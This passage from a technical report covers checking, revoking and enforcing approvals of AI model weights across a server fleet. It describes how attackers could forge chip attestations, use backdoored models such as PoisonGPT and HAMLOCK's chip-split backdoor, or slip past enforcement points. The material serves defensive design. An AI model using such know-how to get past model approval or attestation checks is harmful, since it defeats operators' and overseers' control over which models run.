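The operator should repeat the test while trying to get round each point of enforcement.

| Attempt | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Ask the cluster to start the altered model | The admission controller refuses the job |
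| Start it directly on the server | The loading program refuses the files |
| Start a loading program without the check | The key broker sends no key |
| Run an unencrypted model with an ordinary program | The model may run, but the server gets no customer requests |

Mikhalev tests his cluster in a similar way after every change and once a day. In each test, the cluster must admit one pod and refuse six others, each under the rule that pod breaks.

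## Revoking an approval

Suppose the operator approves a model in March, and in June a researcher finds a backdoor in it. The files on the 10,000 servers haven't changed, so their digest still matches the registry. The publisher's signature is also still valid, because the check uses only the digest, the signature and the public key, none of which the discovery changes. To revoke the approval, the operator has to get new information to every server, possibly while an attacker tries to block it.

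### Models, signers and devices

| Ground | What to revoke | Who needs to know | What can stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor found in an approved model | The model's identifier, and those of all versions made from it | Every server | Other models from the same publisher |
| Stolen signing key | The signer's key or identity | Whoever verifies signatures and approves models | Models that the signer provably signed before the theft |
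| Withdrawn licence | The approval for the use that the licence covered | Every server | The same model for other uses |
| Compromised chip or firmware | The chip's certificate, or the firmware version | The authority and the key broker | The same models on other servers |

The operator needs separate revocation lists for models, signers and devices. If it revoked the models on a compromised chip instead of the chip itself, 9,999 uncompromised servers would lose those models, and the compromised chip could still run others.

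Revoking a model usually means revoking several identifiers. Each of the operator's five models has six, one for each combination of two precisions and three chip generations. If the operator revokes only the identifier of the version that the researcher examined, the other five versions, which have the same backdoor, may still run. The conversion records show which versions came from the same source.

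After a signing key is stolen, the operator has to work out which signatures the thief made. Anyone who holds a long-lived key can put any date on a signature, so the date doesn't prove when it was made. An independent timestamp can show that a signature is older than the theft. Sigstore's log, for example, provides one for signatures made with its short-lived certificates. Without such a timestamp, the operator should treat everything signed with the stolen key as suspect until the publisher confirms the digests through another channel.

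When the authority revokes a signer, the signer's models stay in the registries. The registry entries contain model identifiers, and the servers no longer check the publisher's signature. The authority therefore has to record which signature each approval relied on, so it can find and revoke the affected models too.

A compromised machine can't be trusted to check whether it has been revoked, so the authority and the key broker must check. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the company's service for this, which reports whether a device's certificate is good, revoked or unknown. In its example, the answer is valid for 24 hours and the query leaves out the nonce, so an attacker could replay a "good" answer after a revocation until the 24 hours run out.

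The operator's next step depends on what NVIDIA has revoked. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends replacing the GPU if a certificate in its own chain has been revoked. If the revocation concerns the driver or the VBIOS, the operator can switch to an unrevoked version. If a firmware flaw affects all 10,000 servers, revoking the old version before installing the new one would prevent them all from obtaining a key.

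NVIDIA attaches a warning to its attestation results when the revocation reason is "CERT_HOLD", the usual term for a suspension that the issuer can lift. A similar status would be useful for a model under suspicion, because the operator could stop the model within minutes and then take days to investigate.

### Four ways to tell the servers

A revocation list is a signed list of the approvals the authority has withdrawn, which servers download at intervals. With a live status query, a server checks one model's status just before loading it. A short-lived approval expires unless the authority renews it. A vendor or operator installs a pushed deny list on the machine, which then blocks anything on the list, even if its signature is valid.

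| Mechanism | Delay before a connected server refuses the model | If an attacker blocks the network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Up to the time between downloads | The server keeps using the old list | Downloading and storing the list |
| Live status query | Almost none | The server fails open or closed | A query for every load |
| Short-lived approval | Up to the approval's lifetime | The approval runs out anyway | Constant renewals |
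| Pushed deny list | As long as installation takes | The server keeps using the old list | Storage on the device, and careful installation |

The mechanisms can also work together. An expiry date on a revocation list, for example, stops a server from using an old copy indefinitely.

### What happened with web certificates

Websites have used most of these mechanisms for years, on a far larger scale than any model registry. The issuer of a site's certificate may have to revoke it if someone steals the matching private key. Browsers could check for revocation with live queries, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

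Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the issuer which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service also used considerable resources. At its busiest, earlier that year, it received about 340 billion requests a month. An outside delivery network handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000.

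According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025), browsers either didn't make these OCSP queries or made them in a way that gave no protection. If a browser fails open, meaning it loads the page when no answer arrives, an attacker who can intercept the connection can get a revoked certificate accepted just by blocking the query.

Firefox used to check for revoked certificates with live OCSP queries, which delayed secure connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. It now checks each certificate locally against a compact list of all revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that the issuers' full lists take up 300 MB, while Firefox users download about 300 kB a day and get an update every 12 hours.

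The saving comes from a filter, a data structure that takes much less space than a list but wrongly reports some valid certificates as revoked. Because public logs record the certificates in use, Mozilla can find these errors in advance and add a second filter to correct them. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025) reports that the whole set from late 2024 fit into 6.7 MB and that updates, sent every six hours, averaged 26.8 kB.

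The operator doesn't need such compression. Even for 20,000 revoked models, a plain list of digests would take up only 640 kB. Chrome's daily list takes up 600 kB and covers about 1% of certificate revocations, but Mozilla considers any such selection unsafe because roughly half of all revocations come without a reason. An authority for models should therefore always give a reason, and servers should treat a revocation without one as urgent.

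In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and software makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes the services that report whether a certificate has been revoked as unreliable, and expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". A browser can check an expiry date without contacting anyone, and a certificate expires even if nobody notices a problem with it or the issuer is slow to act. Issuers must already revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, but the ballot says they don't consistently do so.

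The 47-day limit takes effect on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own maximum from 90 days to 45 by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) announced an optional lifetime of 160 hours, just under a week. This lifetime isn't the default because some websites haven't automated their renewals. According to the certificate company DigiCert, certificates that expire within seven days don't need a revocation list or a status service.

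Local lists and short lifetimes would both suit the operator's registry, because a server can check either one offline when it loads a model. A one-week lifetime would be too long for a backdoored model, but the operator's servers can renew approvals automatically much more often than most websites can renew their certificates.

### What happened with Secure Boot

Secure Boot, the startup check on personal computers, uses a deny list called dbx, which is pushed to computers. The firmware runs a startup program only if the approved list covers the program or its signer and dbx covers neither. Most computers have about 32 kB for dbx. In 2020, the response to one flaw, BootHole, added 150 digests and three certificates, which took up 10 kB, according to Debian's *SBAT.md*.

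In 2023, malware called BlackLotus began restoring old, vulnerable versions of the Windows startup program. The firmware's blocklist, dbx, didn't have room for the digests of more than ten years of these programs, so Microsoft blocked most of them with a separate policy. It later decided to revoke the certificate that had signed them all.

Another solution is to revoke approvals by version number. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes startup programs with signed version numbers. As with Android's rollback index, the machine refuses any program whose number is below a stored minimum. A similar rule for models, such as "nothing below version 4", could cover all six identifiers of every earlier version in one line, if the signed approval includes the version number.

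Installing the revocation has taken Microsoft years. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) says the first protections came out in May 2023 and users had to turn them on by hand. The newer protections are also off by default, and the guidance gives no date for making them compulsory. Once a computer applies the revocation, its owner can't undo it while using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk. Some computers' firmware fails to install the update, some virtual machines no longer start afterwards, and old recovery disks stop working. fwupd's *Plugin*, part of the documentation for a Linux firmware updater, warns that updating dbx before updating the startup program can leave a machine unable to start.

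The operator has an easier task, because its registry has plenty of space and a new edition can reverse a mistake. But the order of installing and revoking models still matters. If a licence ends next month, the operator can install a replacement model before revoking the old one. If the model has a backdoor, the operator may have to stop it at once, so it should always keep another approved model ready.

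Old software can also undermine a new deny list. ESET found 11 forgotten startup programs, called shims, that Microsoft had signed years earlier. Some predate the newer kinds of deny list and don't check them, so an attacker can copy one onto an up-to-date computer and use it to start revoked software. An old version of the operator's own loading program could create the same problem if it didn't check for revocations. When the operator adds such a check, it should also remove the old version's measurement from the list of those the key broker accepts.

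ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, 113 days later. The Microsoft certificate behind them expired on 27 June, but expiry alone wouldn't have blocked them, because Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date. An expiry date on a model's approval would also have no effect if the loading program didn't check it.

### How long an approval should last

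The operator's 10,000 servers hold five registry entries each, or 50,000 in total. Suppose each server renews each entry separately when it expires, and the expiry times are evenly spread. With N entries that each last for a time T, the authority handles N/T renewals per unit of time. A model can still start for up to T after it is revoked. During an outage of length D, a share D/T of the entries expires, or all of them if D is at least as long as T.

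| Lifetime | Renewals per second | Longest time a revoked model can still start | Entries that expire in a one-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.6 | 24 hours | 4% |
| 4 hours | 3.5 | 4 hours | 25% |
| 1 hour | 14 | 1 hour | All, by the end of the hour |
| 5 minutes | 167 | 5 minutes | All, within five minutes |

If entries last 24 hours, about 2,100 expire during the outage and the other 47,900 still work. If entries last five minutes, they all expire within the first five minutes of the outage. If the system fails closed, no server can load a model after that until the authority is working again.

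Five-minute approvals are difficult because the authority must be available almost constantly, even during maintenance. The number of renewals is unlikely to be the problem, since even 167 a second is about 1/800 of the traffic that Let's Encrypt's delivery network handled.

Servers can make outages less harmful by renewing each entry halfway through its lifetime. The authority then handles twice as many renewals, but every entry has at least half its lifetime left when an outage begins. With 24-hour entries, the authority handles 1.2 renewals a second, and no entry expires during an outage of up to 12 hours. With five-minute entries, it handles 333 a second, and entries can start expiring after two and a half minutes. Early renewal doesn't change how long a revoked model can still start, because a server may have renewed its entry just before the revocation.

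A short outage can do much more damage if the expiry times aren't evenly spread. If the operator installs all 50,000 entries at 09:00, they all expire at 09:00 the next day. The authority then receives 50,000 requests at once, and if it is down, every server loses its approvals at the same time. Adding a random delay of up to several hours to each server's first renewal would prevent this.

The operator can avoid most of this work if its entries name a class of servers, because the authority then has only five entries to renew. Suppose the authority issues a new edition of the registry every hour, with entries that last 24 hours. The 10,000 servers then make about three downloads a second, and a connected server receives a revocation within an hour. An attacker who cuts a server off from the network can keep a revoked model loadable for at most 24 hours. No entries expire during an outage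 of up to 23 hours.

For this operator, hourly editions with entries that expire after 24 hours are probably the best compromise. In an emergency, the authority can immediately issue an extra edition and push it to the servers. The short lifetime is then needed only for servers that the push doesn't reach.

### Models already in memory

The server checks the registry only when it loads a model, so neither a 24-hour nor a five-minute lifetime stops a model that is already running. If servers restart once a week, a revoked model with a 24-hour entry could start just before the entry expires and keep running for another seven days, or eight days in total. Five-minute entries would reduce that worst case by only about an eighth, to seven days and five minutes.

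| Method | How soon a revoked model stops | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic recheck | Within a minute or so of the new registry edition | Altered serving software can skip the check |
| Expiring key | When the key or its authorisation runs out | Decrypted weights may stay in memory |
| Forced restart | As soon as the operator restarts that server | Requests in progress fail, and the whole fleet takes hours |

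A periodic recheck takes very little compute. The serving software stores the identifier of each model it has loaded and looks it up every minute in the newest registry edition. It doesn't need to hash the weights again, because the recheck only looks for a change in the approval.

The operator has to decide what the server does when a recheck finds that an entry has expired but the server hasn't received a refusal. If the server stops the model at once, a long outage at the authority takes down the whole service instead of just preventing new loads. If it never stops the model, an attacker can keep a revoked model running by blocking the network. A reasonable rule is to stop the model immediately on a signed refusal, and to let it run for a fixed period, perhaps another 24 hours, when the entry has only expired.

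With expiring keys, the server must keep renewing its permission. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, for example, software that misses a renewal must stop serving the model and wipe its key. Siddique cautions in the Agentic AI Foundation article that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The software must also unload the model, because wiping the key doesn't remove weights that the server has already decrypted.

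Withholding the service's web certificate can be more useful here than withholding the key for the weights, because the load balancer can then stop sending requests to the server regardless of what the server's software does. Let's Encrypt's shortest certificates last 160 hours, which is too long for this purpose. The operator's internal certificate authority could issue certificates that last an hour, and the load balancer should also close any connections still open when the certificate expires.

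A forced restart clears the model from memory and makes the server check the registry again. It doesn't depend on the serving software, because the operator can cut the power. Loading the four remaining models and a replacement takes about three minutes with Modelwrap's checked reads and a 7 GB/s drive, so restarting 100 servers at a time would take about five hours for the whole fleet, not counting startup time. Restarting each server once a day would use about 0.2% of its time, and no model could run for more than a day without a check.

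The operator can use rechecks for ordinary revocations and restart only the servers that don't confirm within a few minutes that the model has stopped. If a server keeps running the model despite both measures, its certificate still expires within an hour, which limits the damage.

### A revocation drill

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires the web's certificate issuers to keep a plan for revoking many certificates at once and to test it every year, because earlier incidents had exposed problems with readiness, communication and replacing certificates in time. A draft rule in Wilson (2024), *MRSP 3.0*, would have required issuers to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. The later guidance in Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* also accepts simulations and discussion exercises as tests. Under this guidance, a plan should include the criteria that trigger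 it and a target time for each phase.

The operator can run a real revocation without affecting customers. It approves a harmless test model as a sixth entry and starts it on 100 randomly chosen servers that include every type of chip. It then switches off five of these servers and disconnects another five from the network. A program sends each copy of the test model a request every second, so the log shows when each one stops answering. Someone then reports an invented backdoor to the team on duty.

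The operator should time:

- how long the team takes to confirm the report, find all the model's identifiers and sign the revocation
- when half of the connected servers, 99% of them and the last one accept the new registry edition
- when the test model last starts successfully on any server
- when the last running copy stops answering
- when a replacement model is ready to answer in its place

These times need targets. If the new edition is pushed to connected servers and they recheck every minute, copies running on them should stop within a few minutes of the signature. Within 24 hours, the five servers without a network should be refusing to start the model, and any copy still running should stop by the end of the extra period the operator allows. When the five switched-off servers are turned back on, they should fetch the new edition before loading anything. The operator should also count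 any genuine models stopped by mistake.

The drill should also cover signers and devices. The operator picks one publisher and times how long it takes to list every approval that relied on that publisher's key. The operator then revokes the certificate of one test server and times how long the key broker keeps giving keys to that server.

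## How far the chip and the authority can be trusted

Attestation works only while a chip's secret key stays inside the chip. Since September 2025, researchers have extracted such keys from server processors, in some cases with equipment a hobbyist could afford. The attestation authority can fail in more ways, because it depends on people, laws and money as well as keys.

### What researchers obtained from the chips

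The attacks below affect Intel's TEEs and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines as Intel's TDX does.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and a signing key from inside an AMD protected machine |
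| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC, Milan generation | None, software only | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | None, software only | Access to protected memory, and forged attestation reports |

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks require physical access to the server, because the attacker has to attach a small device to its memory. SecurityWeek has reported the cost of the Battering RAM device and, in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the cost of the WireTap device. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, but they built theirs for under $1,000.

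The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the status "UpToDate", so a customer checking for missing security updates would have found none. With the extracted key, the researchers ran GPU workloads outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, using a report from a GPU in a different computer. A genuine GPU report therefore gives little assurance if someone has forged the attestation of the processor that presents it.

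Intel and AMD replied that these products don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel writes that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against tampering when the attacker has physical access, and that it won't list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It suggests a memory-integrity setting on newer Xeon processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about the type of attack that includes Battering RAM. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. The operator should therefore expect these attacks to work for as long as it keeps the hardware.

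### When a forged statement passes

A verifier can't tell a genuine chip's signature from one made elsewhere with the chip's extracted key, because both come from the same calculation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, mentions a forged TDX statement from the TEE.fail research. The statement's measurements were nonsense, but it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

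The attacker can do this without entering the operator's data centre. They can buy a server with the same type of processor, extract the processor's signing key at home and sign a statement that the server is running the approved loading program. If the key broker accepts any genuine chip with the right measurements, it sends them the decryption key for the weights, and they can decrypt all 140 GB. They can also run PoisonGPT and show customers an attestation for the real model. Revoking the chip's certificate stops this only after someone learns that the signing key was stolen, and the theft can't be detected from the forged statements.

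Designs that sign statements about models generally inherit this weakness. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, exclude attacks on the memory connection and physical GPU swapping from the threats their system covers.

### Tying a chip to a guarded building

These attacks need physical access, so it helps a verifier to know who has the machine, but ordinary attestation doesn't show this. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run it in a basement and produce a TDX attestation that looks like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestations to its data centres.

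*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), by an employee of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate containing the unique identifier of the server's processor. The organisation reads this identifier from evidence signed by the chip's manufacturer. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organisation's certificate. A key from an attacker's own server fails this comparison because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a different chip.

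Registration took at most 7.1 milliseconds of computing per server in Sakurai's tests, or just over a minute for 10,000 servers. The extra comparison added about 5 milliseconds to each verification on Intel machines. If a server is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The prototype supports TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm, though Sakurai could only test Arm's in emulation. AMD already has a similar scheme for cloud providers, and Intel has one for any owner of its processors.

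All of these schemes rely on the organisation's own guards and staff. The Ritual employee's post says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press account that says it takes three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. A server's administrator may already control the kernel, so the operator should not let that person open the server's case alone.

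Guards don't help against an attack that needs only software. AMD designed SEV-SNP to use a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that a chip with old, vulnerable firmware couldn't pass as an updated one. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which all these keys are derived from a Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and could then sign an attestation report for any firmware version.

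AMD said no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw the company had already disclosed. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, firmware has blocked that first step since 2021. But an administrator can reinstall the older firmware, and the forged report will still list the newest version. The operator should therefore not rely on Milan processors for protection against its own administrators. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

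Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked also let a malicious host forge attestation reports without physical access, and that the attack worked every time. AMD has issued updates against several recent software attacks on SEV-SNP. A verifier can normally require the updated version, but on Milan chips the version number in a report doesn't prove that the update is installed.

### A chip that changes the model's answers

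A chip can keep its key safe and still run the model incorrectly. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the accelerator that runs it. The attacker slightly changes the model's weights so that a trigger in a picture produces an internal signal. The model still classifies the picture correctly, but extra circuits in the malicious chip detect the signal and change the answer.

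Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* summarises tests of a backdoor that relies on a malicious chip. With the simplest version of the backdoor, a model running on the chip misclassified every picture containing the trigger, across four datasets. Without the chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of those pictures, and two tools for finding backdoored models detected nothing. The extra circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area, which makes them very hard to find.

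Whether an authenticity check helps depends on who altered the weights. If a manufacturer alters a customer's model before installing it, the digest changes, and a measurement taken outside the malicious chip will detect the change. If the publisher released the altered weights, the digest matches. The operator would then have an authentic model that passed its safety tests but gives the attacker's answers on one particular chip.

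The experiments covered only image classifiers on custom accelerators, and Amgain and colleagues left GPUs out of scope. One of them expects the method to extend to language models, but they have not yet shown this. He recommends examining the finished chip for unwanted circuits and monitoring the model's behaviour while it runs.

NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium have also demonstrated how an attacker who compromises AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without alerting conventional security tools. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes this work, but the company sells protection for such infrastructure.

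### How an authority can fail

The authority's signature can be valid even when its approval is wrong. Someone may have stolen the authority's key, its reviewers may have missed a backdoor, or a government or an owner may have ordered the approval. The authority may also give one customer a different answer from everyone else, or close and leave nobody to renew approvals.

| Failure | Public log of approvals | Two of three authorities must agree | Separate keys for separate duties | Independent rebuilding of reference values |
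|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Exposes the forged approval | Blocks it | Limits what the thief can sign | Shows that the identifier matches no genuine release |
| Mistaken approval | Lets outsiders find it | Blocks it if only one made the mistake | No help | Finds a wrong digest, but not a bad judgement |
| Pressure | Makes a secret approval visible | Blocks it unless two give way | Little help, since one order can cover every key | Exposes a false reference value |
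| Different answers | Exposes them if outsiders compare copies | Blocks a false approval from one authority | No help | No help |
| Closure | Preserves past decisions | The other two continue | No help | Lets a successor check old decisions |

The authority's log would work like Sigstore's, and servers would reject any approval without proof that it was logged. The log would expose a thief and also help people find old mistakes, such as the forgotten startup programs that ESET found. It should leave out private models, because even a digest alone reveals when a company releases a new version.

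A log works only if everyone sees the same one. Suppose the authority signs two versions of edition 500 of the registry, then sends one to 9,999 servers and the other, which adds PoisonGPT, to the last server. Both versions have valid signatures and the same number, so the false one passes the last server's counter check. The servers can detect this by comparing the 32-byte digests of their editions. Two signed editions with the same number and different digests prove that the authority broke its rules or lost control of its key. If the whole fleet received the false edition, only a comparison with outsiders would reveal it. Independent witnesses should therefore sign each edition's digest, and servers should require their signatures.

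The hourly editions described earlier need a key on a connected machine, where a thief is most likely to reach it. Approving models should require a separate key, so that someone who steals the first one can't approve models.

| Key | When the authority uses it | What a thief could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, stored offline | To replace one of the other keys | Replace them all |
| Approval key, stored offline | Once for each decision on a model | Sign a false approval, but not put it in an edition |
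| Edition key, on a connected machine | Every hour | Keep a withdrawn model on the list, or leave out a genuine one |

A thief with the edition key could also sign an edition with a very high number. Every server that accepted it would raise its counter to match and then reject the authority's genuine editions as too old. Servers should therefore refuse a number that is implausibly far ahead. When the root key is used to replace a stolen edition key, it should also be used to authorise a new counter.

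Government pressure is harder to guard against because the order may be secret. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The post suggests that such a letter could force a chip maker to hand over the keys of individual processors, though it calls this speculative. A demand for records also isn't an order to approve a model. If approvals are recorded in a public log, a false approval obtained by a government would be visible there even if the reason for it stayed secret.

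Independent rebuilding works only where outsiders can repeat the process. Anyone can recompute the digest of a public model. Google signs the measurements of its virtual machines' firmware, so outsiders can confirm that a server runs the firmware Google intended. But according to the same post, Google has not published the source code and outsiders can't reproduce the build, so they can't easily check what the firmware does. Model weights are even harder to rebuild, because few outsiders could afford to repeat the training and the result would probably differ anyway.

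### Two of three

Suppose the operator's servers run a model only if at least two of three authorities, A, B and C, have approved the same identifier for the same use. If a thief uses A's key to sign an approval for PoisonGPT, the servers refuse to run it because neither B nor C has approved it. The operator can also tell from the lone approval that something is wrong at A. If C closes, A and B can still approve models. If a government orders A to refuse a lawful model, B and C can still approve it.

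If each authority wrongly approves a bad model with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least two do so is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, or one bad model in 3,400 instead of one in 100. The same formula applies to outages. If each authority is unavailable 1% of the time, a single authority would be down for 88 hours a year, while two or more of the three would be down together for about 2.6 hours.

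Those figures depend on the authorities making mistakes independently. If half of each authority's mistakes come from a test that all three use, the probability of a wrong approval is about 0.5%, only half that of a single authority. Three authorities in one country may also receive the same order. The authorities should therefore use different tests and be subject to different governments.

Withdrawals need another rule, because if A discovers a backdoor and revokes its approval, B's and C's approvals are still enough to run the model. The operator could let any one authority suspend a model for 24 hours while the others investigate. A captured authority could then block a genuine model for a day, but that is usually less harmful than running a backdoored one.

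Relying on several parties works less well for secrets than for decisions. The Ritual employee's post explains that extra operators make a result more trustworthy, because one honest operator can notice a discrepancy, but make a secret less safe, because any of them can leak it. Three authorities are therefore better than one for approvals, which contain no secrets, but three key brokers that each hold the full key to the weights give a thief three places to steal it. The operator can instead split the key so that any two brokers can reconstruct it but one alone can't.

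### Who should run the authority

Chip makers already do part of the verification. In the combined check by Intel and NVIDIA, each company vouches for a different chip and the customer needs both to be right, so it isn't a form of two-of-three agreement. Only the maker can say whether a chip's key is genuine. If the maker also decided which models could run, it could favour its own models or its best customers, and an operator that disagreed would have to buy different hardware.

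The publisher knows exactly which files it released, so it should supply the reference values. But it is a poor judge of its own model's safety and may be slow to withdraw a product that earns money.

An operator is probably the best authority for its own servers, provided that the people who hold the keys have no access to the machines. It knows what it will use the models for and suffers when they go wrong. It can also approve a corrected chat template in an hour, and do so without disclosing its private models. Its customers have less reason to trust its approval, since it might be saving money by serving a quantised model.

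A regulator can demand evidence that companies would rather not give, and people can challenge its decisions in court. It is likely to be slow, and it has no authority outside its jurisdiction. A regulator is better suited to uses where the law already requires a decision, such as medical devices, than to a fleet whose models change every month.

A federation of several bodies copes best with the loss or capture of one member, but its members have to agree on tests, membership and how to handle disagreements, which takes time and money. Majority voting also makes sense only if all members assess the same claim. A publisher's statement that it released a file and a laboratory's statement that the model passed a test are different claims, and the operator may need both.

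### Whether approval should be compulsory

All this assumes that the operator wants to check its models. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. One example rule would require every AI system to be approved before deployment, even for use inside the company that made it, and the system might first have to pass a standard set of tests. Another would require developers to give an independent body digests of all model versions saved during training.

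The case for compulsory approval is that voluntary checks don't restrain the people most likely to cause harm. A developer that expects to fail a safety test can skip it, and an operator can keep running a model that others have withdrawn. If approval is required before deployment, a model is tested before its use can cause harm, and a common list makes a withdrawal apply to everyone. Cankaya also argues that cruder measures, such as the total computing power a company uses for training, show too little about whether it is following such rules.

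The first objection is to the power of whoever keeps the list of verified models. They could delay a competitor's model, refuse one that embarrasses a government, or set tests that only large companies can afford. Having several authorities and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but every model would still need an authority's approval.

Requiring approval would hinder open models most, because people constantly modify them and each new version would need its own review. Spending one hour on each of the more than two million models on Hugging Face would take about 1,000 people working full time for a year. Privately modified models would also be hard to test. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records can send the authority a digest of the weights, but nobody can test a model from a digest. The hospital would have to hand over the weights or let someone run the tests on its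 premises.

Exempting small models or minor changes would remove most of this work, but it would also exempt PoisonGPT, a small model with one edited fact.

Compulsory approval also affects only hardware that checks for it. Accelerators already in use don't perform the check, and their owners have little reason to replace them. PoisonGPT's weights take up about 12 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the model can run on a single consumer graphics card. A rule for registered data centres could still cover the largest models, which need many accelerators in one place. For smaller models, the rule would mostly burden people who comply with it. Compulsory approval is therefore hard to defend as a condition for running every model, and makes the most sense for a few very capable ones.

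### Verification without a chip that both sides trust

If rival countries agreed to such a rule, each would have to check the other's data centres, and neither would trust chips that the other had made. The on-chip licences that some researchers propose would face this problem. Cankaya cites research on ways of tampering with chips during manufacture that even an electron microscope could hardly detect. He adds that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

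His draft therefore does without a mutually trusted chip.

1. Record. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables compute digests of all traffic in and out. The inspecting country receives only the digests, and the data centre's owner keeps the data.
2. Challenge. Later, the inspecting country picks some of the digests at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility on its own site.
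3. Repeat. Each country's own computer repeats the recorded work there and checks that the model was on the approved list and gave the recorded output.
4. Compare. A result leaves the facility only if the two computers agree.

Each country has to trust only its own computer and some simple parts that contain no logic, such as glass splitters that copy the light in a cable. Both countries can inspect these parts. The equipment could be added to existing data centres, and Cankaya expects countries and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

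Inspectors can check only a small random sample of requests, because a cheat has to avoid detection every time. If one request in 1,000 went to an unapproved model and the inspectors repeated 3,000 requests, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

The system would detect an unapproved model afterwards instead of preventing it from running. It also needs guards, and it doesn't cover a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. A mismatch may come from a faulty chip or a rounding difference, so the countries would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate one. Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and some parts, including how to install the equipment securely, are still missing.

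The operator with 10,000 servers can use the same idea without a treaty. It could repeat 0.1% of its customers' requests on accelerators from another maker, using roughly ten servers' worth of work, and investigate any answer that differs by more than rounding can explain. This could expose a malicious chip like the one in HAMLOCK, because the same authentic model would answer correctly on the other hardware. An attacker who used the trigger once would almost certainly go undetected, but if they used it 1,000 times, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of those requests was repeated.
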